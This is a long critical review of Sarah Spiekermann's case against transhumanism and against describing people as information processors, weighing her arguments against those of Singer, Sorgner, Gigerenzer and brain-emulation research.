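# Sarah Spiekermann's critique of transhumanism and of the human being as a machine

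## Spiekermann, transhumanism and the manifesto of 2017

Sarah Spiekermann is professor of information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna) and works on privacy and the ethical design of computer systems. She publicly opposes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. A *Menschenbild*, German for "image of the human", is the set of assumptions about what people are and can do that underlies a theory, a culture or a design. Spiekermann thinks the transhumanist *Menschenbild* is false and contemptuous, and that it leads engineers to build technology that weakens its users.

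### Privacy research and value-based engineering

Spiekermann trained in economics and business informatics. According to *Sarah Spiekermann*, a speaker profile from the engineers' association IEEE, she took her doctorate at Humboldt University in Berlin in 2001, headed a Berlin research centre on the internet economy from 2003 and came to Vienna in 2009. She also co-wrote American and European privacy rules for RFID, the radio tags that companies attach to goods, and advised the European Commission and the OECD, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Sarah Spiekermann*. From 2016 to 2021 she was co-initiator and vice-chair of IEEE 7000, a standard for how companies should handle ethical concerns while designing a system.

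Spiekermann's alternative to transhumanist design is value-based engineering, the method that the IEEE 7000 standard codifies. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) describe how a project team, guided by a specialist with ethical training, first studies the setting in which the system will run. The team then asks a wide group of affected people what values the system would promote or harm at scale, what it would do to its users' character over time, and which personal maxims it touches that the team wants to preserve. It sorts the answers into core values, which people want for their own sake, and value qualities, the concrete ways in which a core value is realised or undermined. It draws on law and philosophy to fill the gaps. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the results, checking among other things that the organisation does not use people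 merely as a means. The team next turns each pair of value and quality into a requirement, for instance that a layperson can understand at once what he or she is consenting to. Engineers ask what could threaten each requirement, design a control against each threat, and record the whole chain from value to control in a register.

The evidence for the method comes mostly from case studies by Spiekermann's own institute. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told her that the method changed 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. A telemedicine company was less open to change because its managers had already fixed the business purpose. The method also has its own *Menschenbild*. Spiekermann and Winkler credit ordinary people with "value feelings", an intuitive access to what matters that designers need to learn from.

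### What transhumanists say about themselves

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. That year, they also joined Max More and nineteen others in drafting *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), in which they envision "broadening human potential by overcoming aging" and other limits. The wording has since changed, and the board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted the present version in 2009. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls human nature "a half-baked beginning that we can learn to remold in desirable ways". The hoped-for result is the posthuman, a being with far greater capacities than people have now. Bostrom's programme includes medicine, space colonisation, superintelligent machines, better institutions and psychological techniques.

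Other leading figures emphasize different ideas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees technology as continuing biological evolution by other means and believes humanity has nearly "beaten evolution". More presents transhumanism as a project of science and reason opposed to religion. The Viennese philosopher of technology Mona Singer describes both views in her essay *Was vom Transhumanismus übrigbleibt* ("What remains of transhumanism", 2020).

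In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom traces the movement's long ancestry through Francis Bacon and Immanuel Kant. He includes Benjamin Franklin's wish to be preserved in a cask of Madeira and revived a century later. Bostrom writes that after Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859), it became plausible to regard present-day humanity as an early phase of evolution. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960, when they proposed adapting the human body to space travel instead of building spacecraft around the body's needs.

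Bostrom regards transhumanism as an extension of humanism, since humanists wanted to improve people through education and transhumanists add medicine and engineering. Posthumanism is a wider and looser label for views about what comes after the human being or after humanism. Some writers count transhumanism as a branch of it, but Singer treats the two as opposed because posthumanists such as Donna Haraway and Bruno Latour reject the idea that the human being stands at the centre of things. Coeckelbergh (2018) notes in *Transzendenzmaschinen* that transhumanism itself covers many directions, some close to the natural sciences and others to European philosophy. This variety makes any general charge against transhumanists hard to prove.

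### The manifesto

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, had already signed such a charge by then. On 19 June 2017 the Swiss daily *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* published "Against Transhumanism" (*Wider den Transhumanismus*), by Franck, Spiekermann and colleagues (2017). The other signatories were Peter Hampson, Charles Ess and Johannes Hoff, and the six held chairs in fields from psychology and architecture to theology. Their summary states that genetic, nano- and neurotechnology are giving humanity the means to direct its own evolution, and that this is dangerous. Echoing Marx and Engels, they open with the spectre of transhumanism, which haunts more than Europe, and warn that its "priests and augurs" (Singer quotes the German) already occupy laboratories, universities, global companies and political institutions.

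In a later essay, Spiekermann gives the manifesto's definition of transhumanism in English, as "a negative perspective on human nature" combined with a "techno-scientific vision of how we should improve". Transhumanism, on this definition, involves a superstitious faith in science as saviour and a "distanced contempt" for people as fragile, mortal, sentient and self-aware beings with a bodily sense of being a "who" and not a "what". The German wording that Singer quotes from the newspaper is harsher, a contempt "without empathy" (*empathielos*).

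The charge is partly right. Transhumanists openly want to be rid of frailty and of death from old age. Singer also cites a passage in which Bostrom imagines men taking their first steps towards posthumanity by staying at home with Proust instead of getting drunk with their mates and discussing football. The passage sounds somewhat disdainful. But the charge is wrong about sentience, since Bostrom wants richer perception and greater emotional capacities. A low opinion of a condition is also different from contempt for the people in it. The transhumanist James Hughes points out that some people are born ill and die young, and he argues, perhaps naively but without evident contempt, that technology could even out this inequality.

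In Singer's paraphrase, the manifesto's second charge is that transhumanists in the digital age reduce reality to information and people to information objects, that is, to things that data could describe completely. The six also object to artificial intelligence as a new standard of reason, because an algorithmic idea of rationality cannot capture what it is to be human. Spiekermann's later critique of what she called computer anthropology, the description of people as if they were computers, developed from these objections.

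### Money, influence and attention

Later in 2017 Spiekermann turned the manifesto into a political argument for the Global Drucker Forum, a management conference in Vienna whose theme that year was inclusive prosperity. She begins *Combating Transhumanism* by claiming that such prosperity needs a benevolent idea of people. She accepts going beyond oneself, provided it means getting to know one's own mix of talents and shortcomings and working on it. She writes that transhumanists lack the patience for that and see ordinary people as "resources", "preference bundles" or "wetware".

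She would once have let them talk, on grounds of free speech. What changed her mind is the money behind them. Large donations, in her account, tie transhumanists to respected universities, and the universities' standing lets them pass off ideas such as superintelligence (an artificial system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks) as scientific or even ethical. Where the elite universities stay closed, they found their own institutions, such as Singularity University in Silicon Valley, which turns out well-funded entrepreneurs every year. From there the ideas reach governments and the United Nations. Films and series like *Ex Machina* and *Westworld* spread the notion that people are information-processing machines. (What the public actually believes is a question she put to a survey only later.)

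Spiekermann then argues that the computer and pharmaceutical industries would gain. Computer companies could sell implants for every human body, along with sensors, databases, robots to look after the implanted and artificial intelligence to advise them. Pharmaceutical companies could sell stimulants, antidepressants and gene tests. Spiekermann wants politicians and university heads to learn to tell scientists from ideologists, and wants the money to go towards the wellbeing of people as they are, with their "many potentials currently stultified, waiting to be realised". The transhumanists' declaration of 2009 contains nearly the same thought, that humanity's potential is "still mostly unrealized". The two sides disagree about whether to realise it through self-knowledge or through engineering.

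Spiekermann documents very little of her argument about money. She names Kurzweil, Singularity University and a few films and series, but no donor, no sum, no university that took a donation and no United Nations decision that a transhumanist influenced. She infers the sources of funding, saying that an outsider can spot them by asking which industries benefit. But an industry may profit from an idea it never paid for, and most of the profits she lists are hypothetical.

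The tone does not help the argument. Spiekermann calls the entrepreneurs "brainwashed" and the ideas "crazy". The "graceless ideology" of the English text becomes a malicious (*bösartig*) one in the German version, *Vorsicht vor dem Mensch 2.0* ("Beware of Human 2.0"), published in Harvard Business Manager in 2017. Spiekermann also complains that advertisers promote "crippled humans (called 'cyborgs')" as an ideal. If she means people with prostheses, the phrase conflicts with her defence of human frailty.

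Others have since given the suspicion somewhat more substance. Singer points out that leading transhumanists have commercial interests in the field: Kurzweil held a senior engineering post at Google, and More ran what she calls the world's largest cryonics company, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Hoff, in *Transhumanismus als Symptom symbolischer Verelendung*, describes transhumanism as the ideological superstructure of an economic agenda that giant corporations pursue. He cites Joichi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who wrote that Silicon Valley companies sell faith in exponential growth as a new religion. Ito's opinion is informed, but it is not financial evidence. The German-language debate continues. In June 2026, the subtitle of Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Transhumanismus und liberale Demokratie* described techno-optimism as a rejection of the art of politics.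 In November, Christoph Deutschmann reviewed Martin Schürz's book on tech billionaires and their pursuit of immortality in Soziopolis' *Unsterblichkeit*.

Spiekermann expects the movement's promises to collapse. As an economist, she trusts the "invisible hand" to discredit them, since no chip can protect anyone from death. Her one remaining fear concerns attention. She writes that many people are forgetting how to control it because their devices constantly distract them and reward them for giving in. She expects voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri to soon tell them what is right and wrong, and to do it well enough to draw many people in despite the technology's limits. Humanity could then split into a few who still govern their own attention and a majority who depend on digital things.

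This seems the most plausible part of the essay, but it hardly depends on transhumanism. A company that earns money from screen time has reason enough to distract people, whatever its engineers think about immortality. The German version adds a connection that the other version leaves out. In it, Spiekermann says that transhumanist images of the human, backed by positivist science, are so powerful that society keeps producing technology that weakens people. Showing this would require evidence of what designers believe and how those beliefs enter their products, and she gives none in either version.

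### Singer's objections

Singer wrote her essay in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. She is critical of transhumanism herself, but thinks the manifesto gets it partly wrong. She argues that transhumanists have aimed from the beginning to master nature in the human body, through what she calls cyborg technologies. Building artificial beings and intelligent systems is a different project. Silicon Valley has moved on to AI as its new source of profit, while Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), warns against machines that could escape human control. In Singer's view, critics who treat all this as love of technology overlook transhumanism's eugenic core, the wish to make better humans. Transhumanists call their version of eugenics liberal, because individuals and parents would choose it and no state would force it on them. Singer still sees the authoritarianism of the old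 eugenics in it, because an elite tells others that they need improving. Her example is a proposal by Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache to fight climate change by making volunteers smaller, averse to red meat and, with drugs, more altruistic.

Singer draws the line between bodies and AI too sharply. Bostrom counts superintelligent machines among transhumanist themes, and her own list of transhumanist hopes includes mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the structure or activity of the brain. The manifesto's summary also starts with genes and nerves. Still, she has a point about what is essential to transhumanism. Bostrom writes in the abstract of his *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that transhumanism does not depend on superintelligence or uploading being feasible. Someone who only wants drugs against ageing can be a transhumanist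 without viewing people as information.

Her other main objection, a deeper one, is to the charge by the six that transhumanists misunderstand what it is to be human. Singer replies that no appeal to human nature can justify a halt to technology. She takes the argument from the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who distinguishes three meanings of the phrase: the essence of the human being, its biological equipment, and the way people in fact behave. Critics tend to confuse these. Even if humans have an essence, it does not follow that their biological equipment must stay as it is, and Singer, following Haraway, holds that human nature has always been partly technical. Transhumanists can also make the same appeal, and do, arguing that if people have always striven to exceed their limits, then enhancement is itself human nature.

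Singer also doubts that transhumanism is much of a problem in Europe. It developed in the United States, where some 27 million people had no health insurance in 2020, and she suspects that it presents as a vision the medicine that a welfare state provides. Medicine has always worked against evolution, and what was once an enhancement can become public health policy. Without the medical aims, "little to nothing" remains of the programme apart from liberal eugenics. In Europe she fears technological determinism instead, the belief that new technology arrives by itself and counts as progress. Her argument is a better reply to the manifesto's warning of a transhumanist takeover than to Spiekermann's worry about attention, because Europeans use Alexa and Siri too.

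Given Singer's objection, the manifesto can no longer rely on a fixed human nature, and Hoff, one of its signatories, does not want it to. He rejects the demand for a protected zone of "nature" as a category mistake, since people and their tools evolved together. He argues instead from the lived body. A wearer stops noticing his glasses until they are dirty, and a smartphone likewise becomes part of a person's dealings with the world and awakens wishes that nobody planned. This gives Spiekermann's fear about attention a firmer basis than contempt or corporate money does, and Singer's objection does not affect it.

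The charge of reducing people to information also holds against some transhumanists. Singer herself finds the idea of the body as an endlessly repairable machine highly questionable. She also quotes Sandberg, whose favourite long-term future in 2009 was to scan the brain in detail near death, reconstruct its functional structure and "recreate it as software". So for Sandberg, a sufficiently complete description of a brain would allow the person to survive. He may be wrong, but the manifesto's label of "information object" does not prove it.

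## The argument that people are not information processors

In the 2017 manifesto, Spiekermann and her co-signatories rejected the idea that people are information objects. She later developed her reasons in a newspaper essay, a popular book and a handbook chapter. The essay, *Der Mensch: ein Fehler* ("The human being: an error"), appeared in March 2019 in the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), as part of a series on artificial intelligence. She begins by arguing that AI developers need some idea of what people are, because AI is supposed to work with them, but that she hears no considered idea of this from computer scientists.

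### Bugs, wetware and clocks

The slang Spiekermann hears includes *DAU*, German programmers' term for the "dumbest assumable user", for whom they must keep an application simple. (The abbreviation plays on *GAU*, the worst accident that a nuclear plant's designers have to plan for.) Another favourite is *FSVG*, "error sits in front of device". Chris Urmson, formerly chief developer of Google's self-driving cars, called the human being the last "bug" in the system. She also returns to the transhumanists' "wetware", which alludes to the water in human bodies. Spiekermann concludes that many of these experts picture people as information objects that closely resemble computers. In her view, they leave out that people are integrated systems of body and mind.

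Slang is weak evidence for that. People in all kinds of trades joke about their customers, and a designer who plans for the *DAU* may well produce something everybody can use. Urmson was talking about drivers, and people who drive badly may still judge other things well. Of these examples, only the term "wetware" places people on the same scale as computers.

Her historical comparison is better. She writes that in the 17th and 18th centuries people described the human being on the model of the most advanced machines of the day, the clock and the pneumatic organ. She is wrong that inventors built the first clocks then, since mechanical clocks were already some centuries old, but people did describe humans this way. *Menschenbild und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), by a study group of the Federation of German Scientists (VDW), traces the habit from the 17th century to the present idea of a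 biological data-processing machine. Booms (2025) says that the image of the machine now shapes the image of the human rather than the reverse, and he fears that people will lose the right to decide for themselves. The computer also added the concept of information, which, as Feustel points out in *Am Anfang war die Information*, provides the common unit needed to compare thoughts or feelings with semiconductors.

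The history gives some reason to distrust the latest comparison, but it cannot refute it. Physiologists learned much by treating the heart as a pump. A computer also differs in kind from a clock, since Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine, given the right instructions, can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Someone who calls the brain a computer is therefore claiming that rules of some kind describe what it does, rather than comparing it with a particular mechanism, and critics need to answer that claim separately.

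### Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau

In the SZ, Spiekermann also traces the low opinion of people back to churches that called them sinful. She thinks the word mainly meant humility, but it was useful to the powerful, and in the 17th century it merged with Thomas Hobbes's picture of the human being as a lone wolf. That picture still underlies *homo oeconomicus*, the selfish optimiser of economics textbooks. It displaced Aristotle's political animal, who can cultivate virtue. On her reading, John Locke kept the negative view because he thought the state's main task was to protect private property against other people. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought people were good by nature but corrupted by society, above all by city life, so the state has to step in. She argues that churches, states and businesses gladly adopted these theories, since only bad people need someone to manage them and protect them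 from themselves.

Spiekermann treats Locke and Hobbes too hastily. Locke included life and liberty in what he called property, and he used the theory to limit governments and to justify resistance to them, so he hardly supports managing the people from above. Hobbes would serve her much better as a forerunner of the view of humans as computers than as a source on selfishness alone, but she overlooks the passages that would help her most. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651) he compares the heart to a spring, the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels, and in *De Corpore* (1655) he writes that by reasoning he means computation.

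The genealogy also conflates the idea that people are wicked with the idea that they are machines, though the two have little to do with each other. Many preachers thought people wicked without thinking them machines, and someone who sees people as machines need not think badly of them.

Spiekermann's book *Digitale Ethik* followed in April 2019. Tauss (2019), who interviewed her for the Austrian weekly *Die Furche*, says its central message is that the new is not automatically good, nor the digital automatically better. Spiekermann places transhumanism at the end of a chapter on the belief in progress, under the title "an ideology of lovelessness". She compares two opposed images of the human being, turns to the roots of the negative one and finishes with the transhumanists' "loveless ideas". Earlier in the chapter she discusses the faith in models as a means of controlling nature, and models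 that become dangerous because they replace reality. In that context, the computer-like human being is another model that its users have mistaken for reality. The charge of lovelessness is also more careful than the 2017 charge of contempt, because it is easier to believe that transhumanists lack a feeling than that they are actively scornful.

### Software, memory and data

Spiekermann states the argument most exactly in a set of slides, *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick* (2022), where she lists three assumptions and rebuts each one. She credits the list to her chapter "The idea of humankind within digitalization" in Springer's *Handbook of Ideas on Humankind* (2023). She calls the assumptions computer anthropology and says they are "simply wrong".

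The view that people are information processors assumes that body and mind are separable like hardware and software. A program can move from one laptop to another because it doesn't depend on the particular chips. Spiekermann replies that thinking constantly alters the bodily structures that are supposed to be the hardware. Learning a piano piece, for example, changes the connections between a person's nerve cells, so the piece doesn't run on a fixed machine.

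That argument refutes the comparison with a laptop but not functionalism, the theory in the philosophy of mind that most people who describe humans as information processors rely on. Functionalists, following Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s, define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it is made of nerve cells or something else. A functionalist can accept that thinking rewires the brain and count the rewiring as part of the function. The connections in artificial neural networks also change with training, and these networks run on ordinary chips. To refute functionalism, Spiekermann would have to show that minds depend on some property of living tissue that no other material could reproduce, and she does not try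 to.

The computational theory of mind is more specific and more open to objection. Its defenders hold that thinking consists of manipulating internal symbols according to rules. Spiekermann's remark in the SZ that people do not have purely cognitive "hard-disk brains" has some force against this view, because moods and bodily habits do not look much like symbols. Jerry Fodor, the theory's best-known advocate, doubted that it could explain how people recognise what is relevant to a problem. But cognitive scientists have also proposed other kinds of computation, including neural networks without explicit symbols, so the remark counts against only one version of the theory.

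Another assumption on her list is that human identity consists of memory data that can be retrieved unchanged. Spiekermann answers that human life has no observer perspective, and that only the self has an identity, which is "never static". Her brief rebuttal seems to make two points, that memories change and that a record made from outside is not the life a person leads from inside. Mitscherlich-Schönherr (2021) develops the second point in *Das Gelingen der künstlichen Natürlichkeit*, against scientists who want to read feelings off brain activity. She argues that they do justice neither to a person's own experience nor to what people experience with one another.

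Thomas Reid's 18th-century objection to Locke supports Spiekermann's criticism on memory. The view does come from Locke in this case. He wrote in 1694 that a person reaches back as far as her consciousness of past actions does. Reid imagined a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. The officer remembered a beating he got as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. By Locke's test, the general both is and is not the same person as the boy. Modern followers of Locke repair the theory with overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, which are no longer static. Few careful defenders of mind uploading would accept the assumption in the form Spiekermann attacks.

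### Three bits, whatever they mean

The remaining assumption is that the whole process of life is a stream of data or information, so one can model a human being as an information object. Spiekermann's reply depends on the meaning of "information", a word that computer scientists and humanities scholars use differently.

Computer scientists' use of "information" goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 wanted to know how much a telephone or telegraph line can carry. He measured the information in a message by how many alternatives it rules out. Suppose a hospital can send a family one of eight equally likely messages. Numbering them takes three binary digits, from 000 to 111, so each message carries three bits (log₂ 8 = 3). One message may say that the patient is recovering and another that she has died, but each would still carry three bits if all eight were replaced with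 nonsense syllables. Shannon wrote that the semantic aspects of communication are "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each message, so the average depends only on these probabilities. If "no change" goes out half the time and the other seven messages share the other half equally, the average falls to about 2.4 bits, because the family can guess the next message more often.

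Spiekermann counters this by quoting the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who wrote that "information is only what is understood". By his standard, a family that cannot read the hospital's language receives no information, even though the line has delivered its three bits. *Uninformative Information* compares a computer that copies or processes data to a parrot that repeats a message perfectly, since neither becomes better informed by doing so.

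The distinction is sound and exposes a real mistake. Engineers can measure a nerve's signals in bits, but it does not follow that those bits contain what the person feels or means, any more than the number three contains the news about the patient. Puzio (2023), in *The Future of Humanity*, finds much the same confusion among transhumanists. She writes that they trace mind and bodily experience back to information but leave information undefined. They make a similar mistake with genes, which do not carry information in the semantic sense and whose effects depend on their surroundings.

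A cognitive scientist could still reply that "information processing" in her field never referred only to Shannon's measure. She means that some brain states represent things, such as a face, and that other states use those representations. How representation arises is an unsolved problem, but the fact that "information" has two meanings does not show that the problem has no solution.

Von Weizsäcker is also a risky authority for Spiekermann to cite. According to Mutschler (2004), he believed that the substance of all things is information, that information is the same as mind, and that matter is only its reflection. On that view a human being is entirely information, so he would hardly have objected to calling people information, though he would have objected to reducing them to Shannon's bits.

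### Mind uploading and the state of brain emulation

Spiekermann does not discuss mind uploading in the essay or the slides, so the case against it is reconstructed from her premises. On this reconstruction, anyone who expects to survive an upload must assume that a scan can capture everything that makes them who they are, and that a computer can run the result without their body. Spiekermann herself denies that the mind can be separated from the body, that identity is a store of data, and that life is a data stream. If she is right, the uploaded file would not contain the person. This conclusion is also reconstructed, though she would presumably accept it.

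Puzio argues that mind uploading is implausible because a brain cannot work in isolation. She relies on the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who describes three circuits: between brain and body, between both of these and the environment, and between people. Perception, movement, feeling and conscious experience all depend on these circuits. Her argument goes further than Spiekermann's point about thoughts altering the brain.

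But advocates of uploading have seen this difficulty. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed scanning a brain in thin slices and running the resulting model with a simulated body in a simulated environment. Fuchs's first two circuits would then still exist in some form, and the third could too if people talked to the emulation. The dispute is then about whether a simulated body is good enough, which is partly an empirical question.

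The copying itself is a bigger problem. If a technician runs the same scan on two computers, two minds will each remember being the original person, and they cannot both be her. A person apparently cannot exist in many copies the way data can. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity matters less than people think and that a good enough continuation is about as good as ordinary survival. Uploaders need something like his view. Spiekermann's slides don't answer it, but her insistence on the self that lives its life from within is at least the right place to start.

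Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple computer model that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. Later that year the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, though they modelled a generic mouse rather than a particular one. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and as of 2026 nobody has mapped the connections of a whole one.

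The fly results count somewhat against Spiekermann, because Shiu and colleagues made correct predictions about a living animal from a static wiring diagram. But the diagram contains little information about how strong each connection is or how hormones and experience change it, and preserving a person would require far more than predicting which neurons fire when a fly tastes sugar.

### Sorgner's reply

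Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher in Rome who shares many transhumanist aims, would say that the argument applies to few transhumanists. In *zur debatte* (2023), the journal of the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, he replies to critics in general and does not single out Spiekermann. He regards reason as part of the evolved body and calls mind uploading "highly implausible". He says critics caricature transhumanism when they describe it as a plan to load personalities onto a hard disk. In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter* (2026), he separates his own "Euro-Transhumanism" from the classic version of Bostrom and Silicon Valley. He gives up perfection and immortality as goals and wants a longer healthy life, which he says is also where transhumanist research is now most intensive.

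Bostrom, too, says that transhumanism does not depend on uploading. The Vienna systems research centre BCSSS classes uploading as technological posthumanism rather than transhumanism, and doubts about the division of mind and body as critical posthumanism. But calling uploading a caricature goes too far. In a conversation with Sorgner that the German computer professionals' association FIfF published in 2016, another transhumanist called it "the holy grail of transhumanism" and said that many like him would like to become machines.

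Sorgner also says that most transhumanists hold a naturalistic view of people. This supports his argument less than it may seem to, because a strict naturalist who does not believe in an immaterial soul can still be a functionalist and think that the pattern of a mind could move to another material.

Sorgner's position is more damaging to Spiekermann's argument because he too rejects the split between body and mind, yet concludes that people should go on extending themselves. He argues that reason belongs to the body and that the body has no sharp boundary, so a smartphone can be part of a person, and taking it away by force can violate that person's bodily integrity. He calls human beings cyborgs from the start because parents and culture have to equip them with language. The unity of body and mind does not settle whether people should extend themselves.

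### The voice assistant and the insurance discount

For Spiekermann the dispute matters because it affects what engineers build. Designers of any automated system must decide how much control to give the person and how much to give the machine, which they call function allocation. She remarks in the SZ that scholars in the humanities would call it the distribution of power. The voice assistant Alexa, for example, could order food for the fridge fully automatically, leave the final decision to the owner, or not influence him at all. She thinks the choice depends on the developers' and their clients' image of the human being, and that those who trust people will leave them in control.

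Spiekermann anticipates the reply that nobody would pay for a bossy machine. In 2017 she relied on the invisible hand to discredit transhumanist promises, but here she does not expect it to protect users. A severely overweight man might get a lower premium by signing a state-subsidised contract with his insurer under which Alexa has only vegetables delivered to him. A car insurer might charge less if the driving assistant takes over. Citing Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, she says such bargains are becoming common.

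The examples show how people can give up control without anyone forcing them. But as with the distracting devices in her 2017 essay, money is enough to explain these systems, since an insurer saves when its customers fall ill or crash less often. The *Menschenbild* probably has more influence on choices that money doesn't settle, such as whether the engineers include an off switch or how easily the man can still order a cake.

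Spiekermann blames behavioural economics in particular. It has replaced *Homo oeconomicus* with a model of people as predictably irrational, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend "nudging" them towards better choices. She fears that digital services will do this all day long, and would allow it only when a user has asked for it. Her vegetable contract, however, is harsher than a nudge as Thaler and Sunstein define it, because a nudge must leave people's options open and their financial incentives more or less unchanged. Thaler and Sunstein could object to the contract too.

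Spiekermann gives two examples of this low opinion of people. She quotes the first page of the ethics guidelines by the European Commission's expert group on AI, which states as a known fact that people are biased in their decisions. She also describes a lecture at ETH Zurich in which a professor counted AI's wins over humans in board games and cancer diagnosis as 1:0, 2:0 and 3:0. She objected that such closed tasks are rare in everyday life, but this objection has dated, as general-purpose models now do a good deal of open-ended work. The same professor recommended the film *Her* as a model for AI, although its lonely hero becomes emotionally dependent on his voice assistant. Spiekermann warns that developers who take such stories as a guide will build machines that encourage the dependence they assume.

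Spiekermann cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer of the Max Planck Society to counter the picture of people as irrational. Drawing on his work, she says that people make many small mistakes but have an excellent "ecological" intelligence and a talent for cooperation. Gigerenzer uses "ecological" to mean that a rule of thumb is rational if it suits the environment in which somebody uses it. For example, someone guessing whether Bremen or Heidelberg is larger may ask only which city has a club in the top football league, and choose Bremen. In simulations from 1996, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule of this type, which goes through the clues in order and stops at the first that separates the two cities. It did at least as well as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together.

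Gigerenzer and Goldstein called their rule an algorithm, and somebody who follows it is processing information. Gigerenzer, Spiekermann's best scientific ally, therefore defends human judgement in the language she objects to, evidently without contempt. His work also gives her a better argument about design than trust alone does. If good judgement depends on how well a rule fits its surroundings, a company that arranges what people see on a screen can make sensible rules fail, and an engineer who wants users to decide well has to give them reliable clues.

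## The case against machine consciousness and superintelligence

Spiekermann thinks AI systems will probably never be human-like, at least while they remain digital and inorganic. Her most detailed statement of this view is the essay *Zum Unterschied zwischen künstlicher und menschlicher Intelligenz* (2020) ("On the difference between artificial and human intelligence"), written for a book edited by the Austrian Council for Research and Technology Development and published by Ecowin. She accepts that AI systems will gain computing power and may one day enrich human intelligence. She blames films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* for the expectation that machines will become human-like, and complains that politicians have begun to share it. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

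### Reason and intellect

The argument depends on a distinction between reason and intellect that Spiekermann takes from ancient and medieval philosophy. Reason (Latin *ratio*) is the ability to collect facts and combine them step by step, and people can largely control it. Intellect (*intellectus*, in Greek *nous*) is the ability to see what matters. People cannot force themselves to understand something, and once they have understood it, they can rarely say exactly how. Spiekermann reserves the word "intelligence" for intellect. She thinks it requires a connection with the thing understood, which people also feel in their bodies, and that AI systems can therefore be reasonable but not intelligent.

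She finds a hint of this connection in the word *nous*, which she mistakenly says shares a root with the French *nous*, "we". The French word comes from Latin *nos*. The idea that understanding depends on a shared world does not rely on this etymology, but her definition of intelligence is a more serious problem. If intelligence includes a bodily feeling, no computer is intelligent, however well it performs, so calling computers unintelligent does not show what they can or cannot do. Her five theses are more informative because most of them name something that the machines lack.

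### Five theses on the limits of AI

*AI systems have little human-like information.* People take in the world through all their senses at once. Spiekermann adds that the brain constantly rewires itself, citing a technical source for the claim that a neuron may replace up to 40 per cent of its synapses in a day. (Her figure of 860,000 billion neurons in a brain is about ten thousand times too high.) Machines can have senses that people lack, for radioactivity or nearby wireless networks, and can share what they measure worldwide. She values this "machine reason" because it differs from the human kind. The thesis is somewhat dated, since language models now learn from an enormous written record of human life, though this information is second-hand.

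*They cannot react like humans.* Someone who sees an injustice feels it at once, in the stomach or down the spine. Spiekermann again calls this a value feeling and, citing the philosopher Max Scheler, says that people also feel drawn to friendship or safety in this way. A robot can report a stomach ache without having one. It can also read a face and choose a fitting answer, but it has no self to bring to the encounter. In a footnote, she mentions that Daniel Dennett and others deny that the material makes the difference. She replies that they have not proved it, though she has not proved the opposite either.

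Spiekermann argues that machines cannot think like humans because they calculate with coded data, whereas people recognise whole shapes of meaning, which she calls *noemata*, after Edmund Husserl. In her example, a system that has learned that good people stop at red lights will condemn a man who runs across to save a child, unless it has already learned that exact sequence. This was a fair description of many systems in 2020. Current language models readily explain why the rescue justifies crossing, so the example no longer shows a limit on what machines can do, even if they have no idea of goodness in Husserl's sense.

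*Machines have no human-like motivation.* The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber uses "intrinsic motivation" for a component that rewards a program for discovering new patterns in its data. Spiekermann objects that people often want something familiar for its own sake, such as belonging or quiet, and want the right amount of it, not the maximum. She is right that Schmidhuber's term means something else in psychology. But a program that maximises a number still acts on the world, whether or not it values anything.

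Spiekermann argues that machines lack human-like autonomy. The American Defense Science Board calls a system autonomous if it can choose how to reach a goal. Drawing on Kant, she replies that a drone can neither choose nor refuse its mission, so others govern it. She argues that even a general AI that set its own goals would lack human autonomy, because people consider others partly out of their own vulnerability and fear of exclusion, while a machine does not care whether someone cuts its power.

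Spiekermann expects confusing the two kinds of intelligence to harm people. Society would need rules for the supposed new species, covering questions such as whether it is right to kick a robot or whether switching one off kills it, and these rules would restrict human freedom. Authorities and companies would let AI judge who will commit a crime or do well in a job, although each life is too particular for the training data to cover. She also suspects that the comparison defames people and that selling software as human-like is tacit deception. The danger to offenders and job applicants is the most concrete of these harms, and it requires only that officials trust a system too much.

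### Dead matter and living bodies

In August 2025 the Austrian weekly *profil* asked Spiekermann about experts who feared that a superhuman AI could act on its own and destroy humanity. She replied in *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025) ("... then we are at the mercy of the machines") that hardly any of the computer scientists she talks to share the idea. She said they do not believe that dead matter can become independent, come to life and acquire a consciousness of its own. She called language models "probability machines" that string words together by likelihood and can only associate.

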